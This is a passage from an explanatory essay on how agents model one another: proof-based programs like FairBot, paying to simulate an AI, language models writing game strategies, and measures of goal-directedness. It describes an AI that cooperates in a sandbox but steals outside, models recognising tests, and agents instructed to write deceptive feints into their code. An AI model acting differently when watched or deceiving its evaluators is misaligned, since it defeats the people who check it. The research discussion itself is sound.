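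Filan objects that the program also cooperates with one that always cooperates, when it could earn $4 by defecting. Oesterheld agrees that exploiting such programs would be desirable but thinks it is hard to do safely. A strategic opponent might choose at random between a program that always cooperates and a second program that cooperates only with programs that cooperate with the first. An encounter with the first program could then be a simulation that the second is running as a test.

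### FairBot and Löb's theorem

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), by Mihaly Barasz, Paul Christiano, LaVictoire and others, describes FairBot, a program that predicts its opponent without running it. FairBot searches for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

Löb's theorem, a result in logic, lets two FairBots avoid the circle that traps two programs that simulate each other, even though each FairBot needs a proof about the other's search for a proof. According to the theorem, if a formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P. This is surprising because "if P is provable, then P is true" sounds easy to prove for any P. But a system that could prove it for every P could also prove every P, including false statements.

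*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) applies the theorem to FairBot formally. In plain words, the steps are these.

1. Let P be the statement "FairBot cooperates with FairBot".
2. If there is a proof of P, FairBot will find it and cooperate, which makes P true.
3. Step 2 follows from FairBot's code, so the formal system can prove it.
4. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove P.
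5. Both FairBots find the proof and cooperate.

The same argument also works if cooperation and defection are swapped. A program that defects if it can prove that its opponent defects, and otherwise cooperates, would always defect against itself. Filan compares the proof to a self-fulfilling prophecy, so it matters which outcome the program tries to prove.

No program can search through infinitely many proofs and then give up, but Andrew Critch later showed that two FairBots with limited searches also cooperate if both limits are high enough, even if the limits differ. FairBot never cooperates with a defector if its formal system proves only true statements, whereas Oesterheld's program cooperates with one with probability e. But FairBot needs an opponent it can prove things about. Oesterheld doubts that there are many such programs in practice, and he and Filan both see the proofs partly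 as a metaphor for well-founded beliefs.

*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) shows that the two kinds of program can also cooperate with each other. The easiest case involves a simpler relative of FairBot that searches for a proof that *if* it cooperates, its opponent will too. This is easy to prove against Oesterheld's program, which either cooperates outright or copies its opponent's move. The proof-based program therefore cooperates, and so does Oesterheld's program.

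Löb's theorem can also lead a program that predicts itself to make a bad choice. *Embedded Agency* describes an agent that can take either $5 or $10 and searches for proofs about what each choice would yield. The agent would take the $5 if it found a proof of the statement "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get nothing". The first half would then be true, and so would the second, because in logic an "if" statement about something that doesn't happen counts as true. A proof of the statement would therefore make it true, so by Löb's theorem a proof exists. If the agent searches for long enough, it finds the proof and takes the $5.

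### Paying to simulate

The programs described so far can read each other for free. In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) studied the case where only one side can simulate the other and has to pay to do so. In their main example, Alice has $100,000 and is deciding whether to let a company's AI invest it. If she trusts the AI and it cooperates, she and the company each gain $25,000. If it defects, she loses her $100,000 and the company takes $150,000. Without simulation, the company would almost certainly have the AI defect, so Alice doesn't invest.

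Now suppose Alice can pay $7,000 to run the AI in a sandbox and learn what it will do. If she always paid, the AI would always cooperate, so she could save the fee by trusting it without the test. But if she always did that, the AI would defect. In the new equilibrium, both choose at random.

- The company earns $25,000 by cooperating. By defecting, it earns $150,000 if Alice trusts it blindly and nothing if she simulates. These are equal on average if she trusts it blindly one time in six and simulates the other five.
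- Simulating saves Alice $100,000 whenever the AI would have defected. That is worth exactly the $7,000 fee if the AI defects 7% of the time.

Alice gains $16,250 on average and the company gains $25,000, so both are better off than if she walks away. If the fee falls to $1,000, the AI defects only 1% of the time, but Alice still simulates five times in six. A lower fee makes the AI more trustworthy without making Alice check it more often. But there is still an equilibrium in which the company usually defects and Alice leaves without checking.

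In other games, the ability to simulate can hurt the player who has it. Here the simulator chooses the row, and the simulator's payoff is listed first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Left is better for the column player whatever the simulator does, so without simulation the simulator expects left, goes down and gets 2. But a column player who knows they will be simulated can commit to right. The simulator then does best by going up, which gives the column player 2 and the simulator only 1. Kovařík and colleagues also found that in zero-sum games simulation benefits only the simulator, and that it can harm both players when their cooperation depends on the simulated player keeping something private.

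Their model assumes that the AI can't tell when it is in a sandbox, or at least can't act on that knowledge. If it could do both, it might cooperate in the sandbox and steal the money outside, and Alice's $7,000 would be wasted. Developers already face a version of this problem with language models that recognise when they are being tested.

### Language models as readers and writers of programs

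Until recently, researchers had to write the programs for these games themselves. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested whether language models could write them. They first checked whether the models could predict what a program would do by reading it. The models read 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and had to say whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates.

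The best model tested, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 87.6% of the time. Its accuracy was still 84.2% after the researchers replaced all the names in the code with meaningless strings, so it wasn't just recognising titles such as "Tit for Tat". Writing out their reasoning helped the weaker models a great deal, and one improved from 40% to 80%. The models were significantly worse at predicting programs that make random choices.

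Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner found the right answers by running each program for ten rounds, which is far more reliable than having a language model read it. Reading is more useful when the program can't be run, or when running it would start an endless loop in which two programs simulate each other.

They then had agents based on the language model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. The agents played ten matches in a row. After each match, they saw the opponent's previous code and could rewrite their own. Some agents were told only to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped. They played the repeated prisoner's dilemma and a game about collecting coins on a grid, in which a player who takes the opponent's coin gains one point and the opponent loses two.

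The deceptive agents attempted exploitation most often, and only they wrote feints into their code, but they did not score substantially more than their opponents. The agents told to avoid deception mostly wrote countermeasures, and they also used direct imitation the most. Each pairing had only ten runs, all with the same language model. A different model might deceive more successfully.

An agent that uses a short program to choose its moves is much easier to predict than the language model behind it. An opponent can read the program, test it and sometimes prove things about it, none of which is practical with a model's billions of weights. But this helps only if the program controls what the agent does, and in these games the agent could replace the program after every match.

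## A figure moving through a grid: inferring goals and telling agents from devices

Programs that read each other's code have an exact description of what they are predicting, but a person watching a dot move around a screen has only its path to go on. The amateur at the chessboard knew that the engine was trying to win, whereas the person watching the dot has to work out what it wants, and whether it makes sense to say that it wants anything.

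### From a path back to a goal

A planner starts with a goal and works out a path. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, describe how an observer can do the reverse. For each goal the figure might have, the observer asks how likely the figure would be to take the path it took. Bayes' rule combines the answer with how plausible each goal was beforehand:

P(goal | path) ∝ P(path | goal) × P(goal).

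The observer finds P(path | goal) by assuming that the figure usually chooses well. In the model, each step carries a penalty until the figure reaches its goal, so a good planner takes the shortest route. The figure sometimes makes mistakes, which follow the same kind of formula as quantal response in the number-guessing games. The more a move would add to the expected total penalty, the less likely the figure is to make it.

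Suppose a figure has to get past a wall with a gap in it. The shortest route to the letter A goes around the wall, and the shortest route to B goes through the gap. For either letter, the other route is one step longer. With a precision of 2, a figure that wants A goes around the wall with probability 1/(1 + e<sup>−2</sup>), or 0.88, and a figure that wants B does so with probability 0.12. If both letters seemed equally likely at first, an observer who sees the figure go around should give A a probability of 0.88. With a precision of 0.5, the figure would take the longer route by mistake much more often, and the same evidence would raise the probability of A to only 0.62.

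The observer can then predict the next move by averaging over the goals, weighting each by its probability. If a figure that wants A turns upwards after the wall 90% of the time and one that wants B does so 10% of the time, the chance of an upward turn is 0.88 × 0.9 + 0.12 × 0.1, or about 80%.

Baker and colleagues present this as a precise version of Dennett's intentional stance. Even babies seem to make a simple form of the inference. In earlier experiments, infants six to 12 months old who had seen a shape take an efficient route to a goal expected it to take the most efficient route after the obstacles changed.

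### How closely the method matches people's judgements

Baker and colleagues showed people animations of a dot moving through simple mazes and compared their judgements with four models. In the fixed-goal model, the dot has one goal and keeps it. In the changing-goal model, it can drop one goal for another. In the errand model, it can visit somewhere else on the way to its final goal. The last-move rule ignores most of the path and treats whatever the dot has just moved towards as its goal.

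In one experiment, 16 people watched 99 animations that stopped before the dot reached any of three letters, and rated how likely each letter was to be its goal. In another, 16 people saw a longer path and judged which letter had been the dot's goal at an earlier point. In the last, 23 people saw the dot travel to a single goal up to four times, then predicted which of two routes it would take from a new starting point. The table gives the correlation between each model's output and people's average judgements.

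| Model | Present goal | Earlier goal | Future route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Changing goal | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Errand | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Last move | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

In the first column, the last-move rule does almost as well as the best planning model, because in most of the animations the dot's last move pointed to the same letter as its whole path. The exceptions are better evidence for distinguishing the two. In some animations, the dot had gone around a wall that had a gap in it, and its latest moves suited A and B equally well. People rated A almost twice as likely as B, because a dot heading for B would have used the gap. Under the last-move rule, A and B were about equally likely.

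The future-route experiment separates the models much more clearly. The fixed-goal model always predicted the direct route. People expected a detour if the dot's earlier detours had been large, and especially if it had passed through the same spot from several starting points. This is sensible, because a man who once takes a slightly longer route home from work, past a shop, may just have wandered, but if he also passes that shop on his way home from the doctor's, he probably wants something there.

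These correlations measure how closely the models agree with people, not whether either is right, because a dot in an animation has no actual goal. The instructions also told participants that the dots were intelligent aliens, so participants didn't have to decide whether the dots were agents. No model was best in all three experiments, so a modeller who uses inverse planning still has to know which kinds of goal to consider.

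### Targets that are mistaken about the world

The 2009 model assumes that the figure knows the whole maze. But people often act on false beliefs, and an observer who overlooks this will misread what they want. Ho, Saxe and Cushman, in *Planning with Theory of Mind*, give the example of Harold, who usually buys his lunch from a Lebanese food truck. He saw the truck in the north car park this morning, so he walks there at lunchtime, not knowing that it has since moved to the south one.

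An observer who assumes that Harold knows where the truck is will conclude that he doesn't want Lebanese food today, while one who considers what Harold has seen will conclude that he does and predict that he will be disappointed. If Harold had just looked out of a window over the south car park, the first conclusion would be much more likely to be right.

Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, extended inverse planning to infer what a person wants, believes and has seen from the same movements. The observer still uses Bayes' rule but compares more possibilities. If Harold might want any of three kinds of food and might think the Lebanese truck is in either car park, the observer has six combinations to compare instead of three. Several may fit his path equally well, so it helps to know what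 he could see from where he stood.

### Separating goals from mistakes

Baker and colleagues begin their paper with a woman who is walking down the street, suddenly stops, and runs back the way she came. She may be going somewhere very erratically, she may have changed her mind, or she may have finished an errand such as posting a letter. The paths in the first experiment with the dots were also ambiguous, since they could come from clumsy figures with simple goals or from more careful figures whose goals changed. The fixed-goal model could explain detours only as mistakes, so it fitted best with a precision of 0.5, while the changing-goal model fitted best with a precision of 2.

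In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved that this problem is general. Behaviour comes from a goal and a way of choosing actions, and different combinations of the two can produce the same behaviour. Here are two such combinations for a figure that always heads for a red balloon.

| Goal | Way of choosing |
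|---|---|
| Reach the red balloon | Make the move that serves the goal best |
| Stay as far as possible from the red balloon | Make the move that serves the goal worst |

Both figures make the same moves in every maze, so P(path | goal and way of choosing) is always the same for both. By Bayes' rule, their relative probabilities therefore never change, however long the modeller watches. A figure with no goal, which follows a complete list of what to do in every square, could also make the same moves.

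Armstrong and Mindermann showed that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do, doesn't resolve this kind of ambiguity. Reversing both the goal and the way of choosing makes an explanation only slightly longer. And a realistic account of a person, with all their preferences and biases, is probably more complicated than some of the absurd alternatives.

A modeller who only wants predictions can ignore the problem as long as the target keeps choosing in the same way, because both explanations predict the same moves. The predictions differ if someone gives the figure a perfect route planner that takes over its choices and serves its goal. If the figure wanted the balloon, it will get there sooner, and if it wanted to avoid the balloon, it will flee. Anyone who hopes to help the target therefore needs to know which explanation is right.

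Another reply is to assume that targets are reasonably good at getting what they want. Inverse planning already does this, because its formula makes efficient moves more likely than inefficient ones. So does a definition by the AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy, which *Relative Abstracted Agency* builds on. Her definition takes into account how effectively an agent satisfies a possible utility function and how complicated that function is. A figure that always ends up beside the balloon would score very badly on the goal of avoiding it. Armstrong and Mindermann would not object to making such an assumption, but they argue that the modeller has to make it because it can't be inferred from the behaviour.

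The assumption also fails when a target's mistakes are regular. The cat that meows at a glass wall with food behind it is acting effectively if its goal is to meow at the wall, so the modeller could wrongly conclude that this is what it wants. To avoid this, the modeller could test the cat on problems where its goal is hardly in doubt, learn what mistakes it makes, and allow for the same mistakes elsewhere. This requires assuming that the cat's mistakes carry over from one problem to the next, but that is easier to believe than that the cat wants to meow at the wall.

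### A goal or a rule?

A figure might just be following a list of moves, so a modeller can also ask whether any goal explains its path better than a plain rule does. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) gives a way to calculate the answer. It defines a device as a system described by a rule from inputs to outputs, and an agent as a system described by what it is trying to achieve.

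Their informal examples show why either description can be better. Newton's laws explain why a falling stone follows a parabola, while saying that it "wants" to reach the ground doesn't. The network that proposes moves for the Go program AlphaGo can play well just by reacting to the board, without looking ahead. Yet a full description of its reactions would be an enormous list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is short and useful. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating if it is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple.

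Orseau and colleagues tested the idea on a triangle that moves up, down, left or right through a grid with four coloured balloons. As a device, the triangle reacts only to its context, which consists of the kind of square in front of it and the last move it made. Suppose it has been in a certain context n times, and moved in the four directions n<sub>1</sub>, n<sub>2</sub>, n<sub>3</sub> and n<sub>4</sub> times. Averaged over all the ways it might react, the probability of those moves is

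3! × n<sub>1</sub>! × n<sub>2</sub>! × n<sub>3</sub>! × n<sub>4</sub>! / (n + 3)!.

The device likelihood is the product of these numbers over all the contexts.

As an agent, the triangle wants one of the four balloons. On each step it makes a best move with probability 1 − ε and some other move with probability ε. Since nobody knows ε, Orseau and colleagues average over every value from 0 to 1. If each step has a single best move and the triangle makes it on k out of T steps, the likelihood for that balloon is

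(1/3)<sup>T − k</sup> × k! × (T − k)! / (T + 1)!.

The agent likelihood is the average of this over the four balloons. If agents and devices seemed equally likely beforehand, then

P(agent | path) = agent likelihood / (agent likelihood + device likelihood).

Suppose the triangle takes ten steps to the right across an empty floor. Every step is the single best move towards the red balloon, and the context is the same each time. The likelihood for the red balloon is 10!/11!, or 1/11. The other balloons lie elsewhere and add almost nothing, so the average over all four is about 1/44, or 0.023. The device likelihood is 3! × 10!/13!, or 0.0035. The probability that the triangle is an agent is therefore 0.023/(0.023 + 0.0035), or about 0.87.

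The device description does worse because it has more to learn. It gives the first move to the right a probability of 1/4, then raises this to 2/5, 3/6 and so on, up to 10/13 for the last step. The agent description starts with a factor of 1/4 because it is not known which balloon the triangle wants, but it then gives the ten steps probabilities of 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, up to 10/11.

Most people would find a 0.87 probability of an agent too high for something that has only moved in a straight line. The calculation treats "keep going straight" as one reaction among a vast number, although it is one of the first rules anyone would think of. If the modeller gives this rule a weight of 0.1 among devices, the device likelihood becomes 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.0035, or 0.103, and the probability of an agent falls to about 0.18.

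Watching for longer increases this disagreement. After 100 steps of the same kind, a modeller without the special rule would be 99.8% sure that the triangle was an agent, while one with the rule would put the chance at about 2%. A straight line is poor evidence because a goal and a simple rule both predict it. If the triangle came to a wall and took the shortest way around it, both modellers would learn more.

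Orseau and colleagues also consider counting every possible program as a device, with less weight for longer ones, as in Solomonoff induction. But a program that finds the shortest path to the red balloon and follows it is then a device too, so the device description can never score worse than the agent description by more than the penalty for the extra length of a planner. They suggest also penalising programs that take a long time to run. But then everything may look like an agent, because planning time counts against devices and not against agents. To correct this, they propose a heavier penalty for complicated goals.

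### What the test makes of real paths

Orseau and colleagues moved the triangle along several paths and calculated both likelihoods for each. The last column below, derived from their figures, shows roughly how many times more likely each path was under the better description than under the other.

| Path | Better description | How many times higher |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 200 million |
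| Going straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | 940 |
| Reaching the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | Agent | 98,000 |
| Turning whenever it meets a wall | Device | At least 30 million |
| Heading for one balloon, then another, if goals can change | Agent | 700 trillion |
| The same path, if goals can't change | Device | 1 trillion |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | Device | 12 |

The inefficient trip to the blue balloon is stronger evidence of an agent than the perfect trip to the magenta one. The blue balloon is hard to reach, and a triangle that only reacted to the square in front of it would be very unlikely to get there, even with detours. So inefficiency alone isn't enough to conclude that a target has no goal.

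Whether the path that changes direction looks like an agent's or a device's depends on which goals the modeller allows. If the goal is fixed, half the journey looks like a mistake, and the device description explains the path much better. When Orseau and colleagues let the triangle change its goal at step t with probability 1/(t + 1), as Baker and colleagues' participants seemed to expect dots to do, the agent description explained the path better.

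The random path barely favors either description because neither predicts it well. Assuming that all four moves are equally likely would have given that path a probability about 20 times as high as the device likelihood, which is spread over many other rules.

The wall-follower's result is less convincing than its huge ratio suggests. Orseau and colleagues argue that the rule "when there is a wall in front, turn right" explains the triangle's behavior without any purpose, such as a wish to avoid walls. That may well be the better description, but they never compared the rule with that wish, because the only goals in their calculation were the four balloons. They allowed about 10<sup>14</sup> different fixed rules for devices and four goals for agents. With a longer list of goals, some of the paths could be classified differently.

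### Audere's ratio

*Agents and Devices* looks back at a path and asks which description explains it better. *Relative Abstracted Agency* looks ahead and asks what the modeller would most like to find out. Suppose the modeller can have a truthful answer to one yes-or-no question, which is one bit of information. The question can be about the target's utility function or about its physical state. Audere calls the value of the best question about the utility function TERM and the value of the best question about the physical state SIM, and measures how far the target is an agent for this modeller by

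TERM / SIM.

Audere expects the ratio to be below one for a person modelling a rock, since information about the rock's position is more useful than information about any goals it might have. The ratio should be above one for a person modelling a superintelligent machine.

Suppose a modeller will win $12 for correctly naming which of four balloons the triangle will reach, and thinks all four are equally likely. A guess is worth $3 on average. Learning whether the goal is one of the red and green balloons leaves two possibilities and raises the value of a guess to $6, so TERM is $3. Suppose the most useful physical question is which way the triangle is facing, and the answer raises the chance of a correct guess from 25% to 30%. SIM is then $0.60, and the ratio is 5. If the modeller were instead betting on the next square of a triangle that runs in circles, learning its supposed goal would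 not help, so the ratio would be zero.

A commenter asked Audere how to separate questions about physical state from questions about utility functions, which is a serious problem for the definition. If a chess computer stores its goal as a number in memory, with a plus sign for winning and a minus sign for losing, then "Is the sign a plus?" is a question about both. More generally, if a target's goal depends on its physical make-up, any question about the goal is also a question about the physical state, though perhaps a very long one. The best physical question would then always be at least as valuable as the best question about the goal, so the ratio could never rise above one, even for a superintelligence.

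According to the commenter, Audere suggested limiting how complex each kind of description can be relative to the other. This might work, because a five-word question about a goal could take millions of words to ask in terms of circuits. But the ratio would then depend on where the modeller set the limit and on the language used to describe circuits.

Measuring the value of a single bit can also mislead. One fact about one of a fly's synapses is almost useless for predicting what the fly will do, but all the facts together might allow an exact copy. A low SIM therefore doesn't show that simulation would be a bad strategy for a modeller who can get all the facts, as the developer of a language model can.

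### Changing the world and watching the target adapt

A modeller who can intervene on a system as well as observe it can better tell whether it is pursuing a goal or following a rule. Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, define agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently.

The triangle's ten steps straight to the red balloon could mean that it wants the balloon or that it follows the rule "keep choosing right". To find out which, the modeller could swap the controls, so that "right" moves the triangle left and "left" moves it right, and give it time to adjust. If it wants the balloon and can learn, it will start choosing "left", but if it follows the rule, it will move away from the balloon until it hits something.

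A thermostat would fail, because if someone rewired its heating switch to turn on a cooler, it would keep cooling a cold room. Slime mould does better, since it finds another route when researchers cut the best one. But the tube-flow model suggests that a rule can produce some of this flexibility too.

Ho and colleagues make a related distinction between predicting people from rules about their behaviour and understanding that they act on beliefs and desires. Harold's friend Grace may have noticed that he goes wherever he last saw the truck. This rule predicts where he will go for lunch without mentioning beliefs or desires. It will fail if he finds a gorilla at the car park, and it doesn't help her much to change what he does. Suppose Harold uses the south door only when the truck is to the south, so that his using it is an excellent sign that he will go south. If Grace persuades him to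 use that door while he still thinks the truck is to the north, he will go out and turn north. If she understands that he acts on what he believes, she will tell him to look out of the south window instead.

The causal test requires the modeller to change what the target's actions do, which is easy on a grid and usually impossible with an economy or a foreign government. A target might also have a goal but adapt too slowly to show it before the test ends. Nor does the test solve the problem Armstrong and Mindermann raise, because a figure that wants to avoid the red balloon and always makes its worst move would adapt to the swapped controls exactly as well as one that wants to reach it.

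### Measuring how strongly a target pursues a goal

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (Matt MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proposes a score for how goal-directed a target is, which allows for cases between agent and device. The score measures how much better a modeller can predict the target's choices by assuming that it pursues a certain goal, with some level of noise, than by guessing at random. If the modeller doesn't know the goal, it can try many and keep the one that predicts best.

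With four possible moves, a random guess gives each a probability of 1/4. If the triangle always makes the single best move towards the red balloon, a modeller who assumes it wants the balloon can predict every move with certainty, an improvement of two bits per move. If the triangle makes the best move only 70% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time, the improvement falls to about 0.64 bits. If it moves at random, there is no improvement. A target can therefore score low either because it pursues the goal badly or because it is pursuing another goal that the modeller hasn't tried.

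Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, avoid choosing a particular goal. They imagine two ways of producing a policy, which is a complete set of instructions for what to do in every situation. One is to pick the instructions at random. The other is to pick a reward at random and then find a policy that earns nearly as much of it as possible. The goal-directedness of a policy is the ratio

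P(policy | made for a random reward) / P(policy | picked at random).

These probabilities are hard to compute directly, so Xu and Rivera train a classifier to tell the two kinds of policy apart. If both kinds are equally common and the classifier gives a policy an 80% chance of being made for a reward, the ratio is 0.8/0.2, or 4. Without the special rule for going straight, the triangle's ten steps to the right would have a ratio of 6.5 in favour of an agent.

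Xu and Rivera tested this on 10,000 small artificial worlds, each with ten places and four possible actions, at least one of which always left the target where it was. The most useful clue was how often the policy stayed put, because a target with something to gain elsewhere has little reason to stand still, while a random policy often stands still anyway. The next most useful was how many other places the policy could reach. A neural network did not do significantly better than a simple statistical formula, which they take as a sign that a more accurate classifier would need a different design.

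Xu and Rivera also tried the idea on Llama-2-7B, a small language model from Meta. They trained some copies to predict every token (a word or part of a word) in answers to mathematics problems, and others to predict only one token, chosen at random. Training on one token resembles a world with rare rewards, where a policy has to look further ahead to find them. A classifier using the copies' internal activity could tell the two kinds apart, even on a set of problems it hadn't been trained on. It placed copies trained on ten tokens between the two.

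This shows that the classifier can detect how a copy was trained, but it is much weaker evidence that the classifier measures goals. A language model that learns from one word per answer gets less information than one that learns from every word, and this could change its internal activity whether or not it made the model look further ahead. Xu and Rivera acknowledge that it is hard to establish how goal-directed a model is, because researchers define goal-directedness in different ways. Whether the classifier measures it therefore depends on their assumption that rare rewards make a model more goal-directed.

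### How different sciences choose

Scientists rarely calculate any of these scores before deciding whether to describe something as pursuing a goal. Hallgren compares what six fields put into their models, from behavioural economics to control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with systems such as autopilots. In his table, all six need some kind of goal to make predictions. The goal can be as simple as maintaining a temperature or, in evolutionary biology, leaving more offspring. Only cognitive science also requires the agents it models to have a theory of other minds.

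One of his examples is a colony of bacteria exposed to an antibiotic. Some cells make costly defences and share them with their neighbours, others lie dormant until the danger passes, and the colony as a whole can look like an army with a plan. An economist could describe this with level-k reasoning, in which some cells respond to what less sophisticated cells are doing. An evolutionary biologist would more often use the replicator equation,

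rate of change of a strategy's share = share × (its fitness − average fitness).

If 20% of the cells are resistant with a fitness of 1.5 and the rest have a fitness of 1, the average fitness is 1.1, and the resistant share initially grows at a rate of 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, or 8 percentage points per unit of time. Strategies spread in this model because the cells that have them leave more descendants, not because any cell predicts or chooses anything.

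The equation is more useful to a biologist who wants to know how common resistance will be next month, because it gives a number and doesn't require anyone to say what a bacterium believes about its neighbours. Hallgren's table is only illustrative and records what each field assumes, not how accurately its models predict, so it doesn't test whether the equation is more useful. To find out whether level-k reasoning improves predictions about bacteria, someone would have to fit both models to some colonies and compare their likelihoods on others, as Wright and Leyton-Brown did with people.
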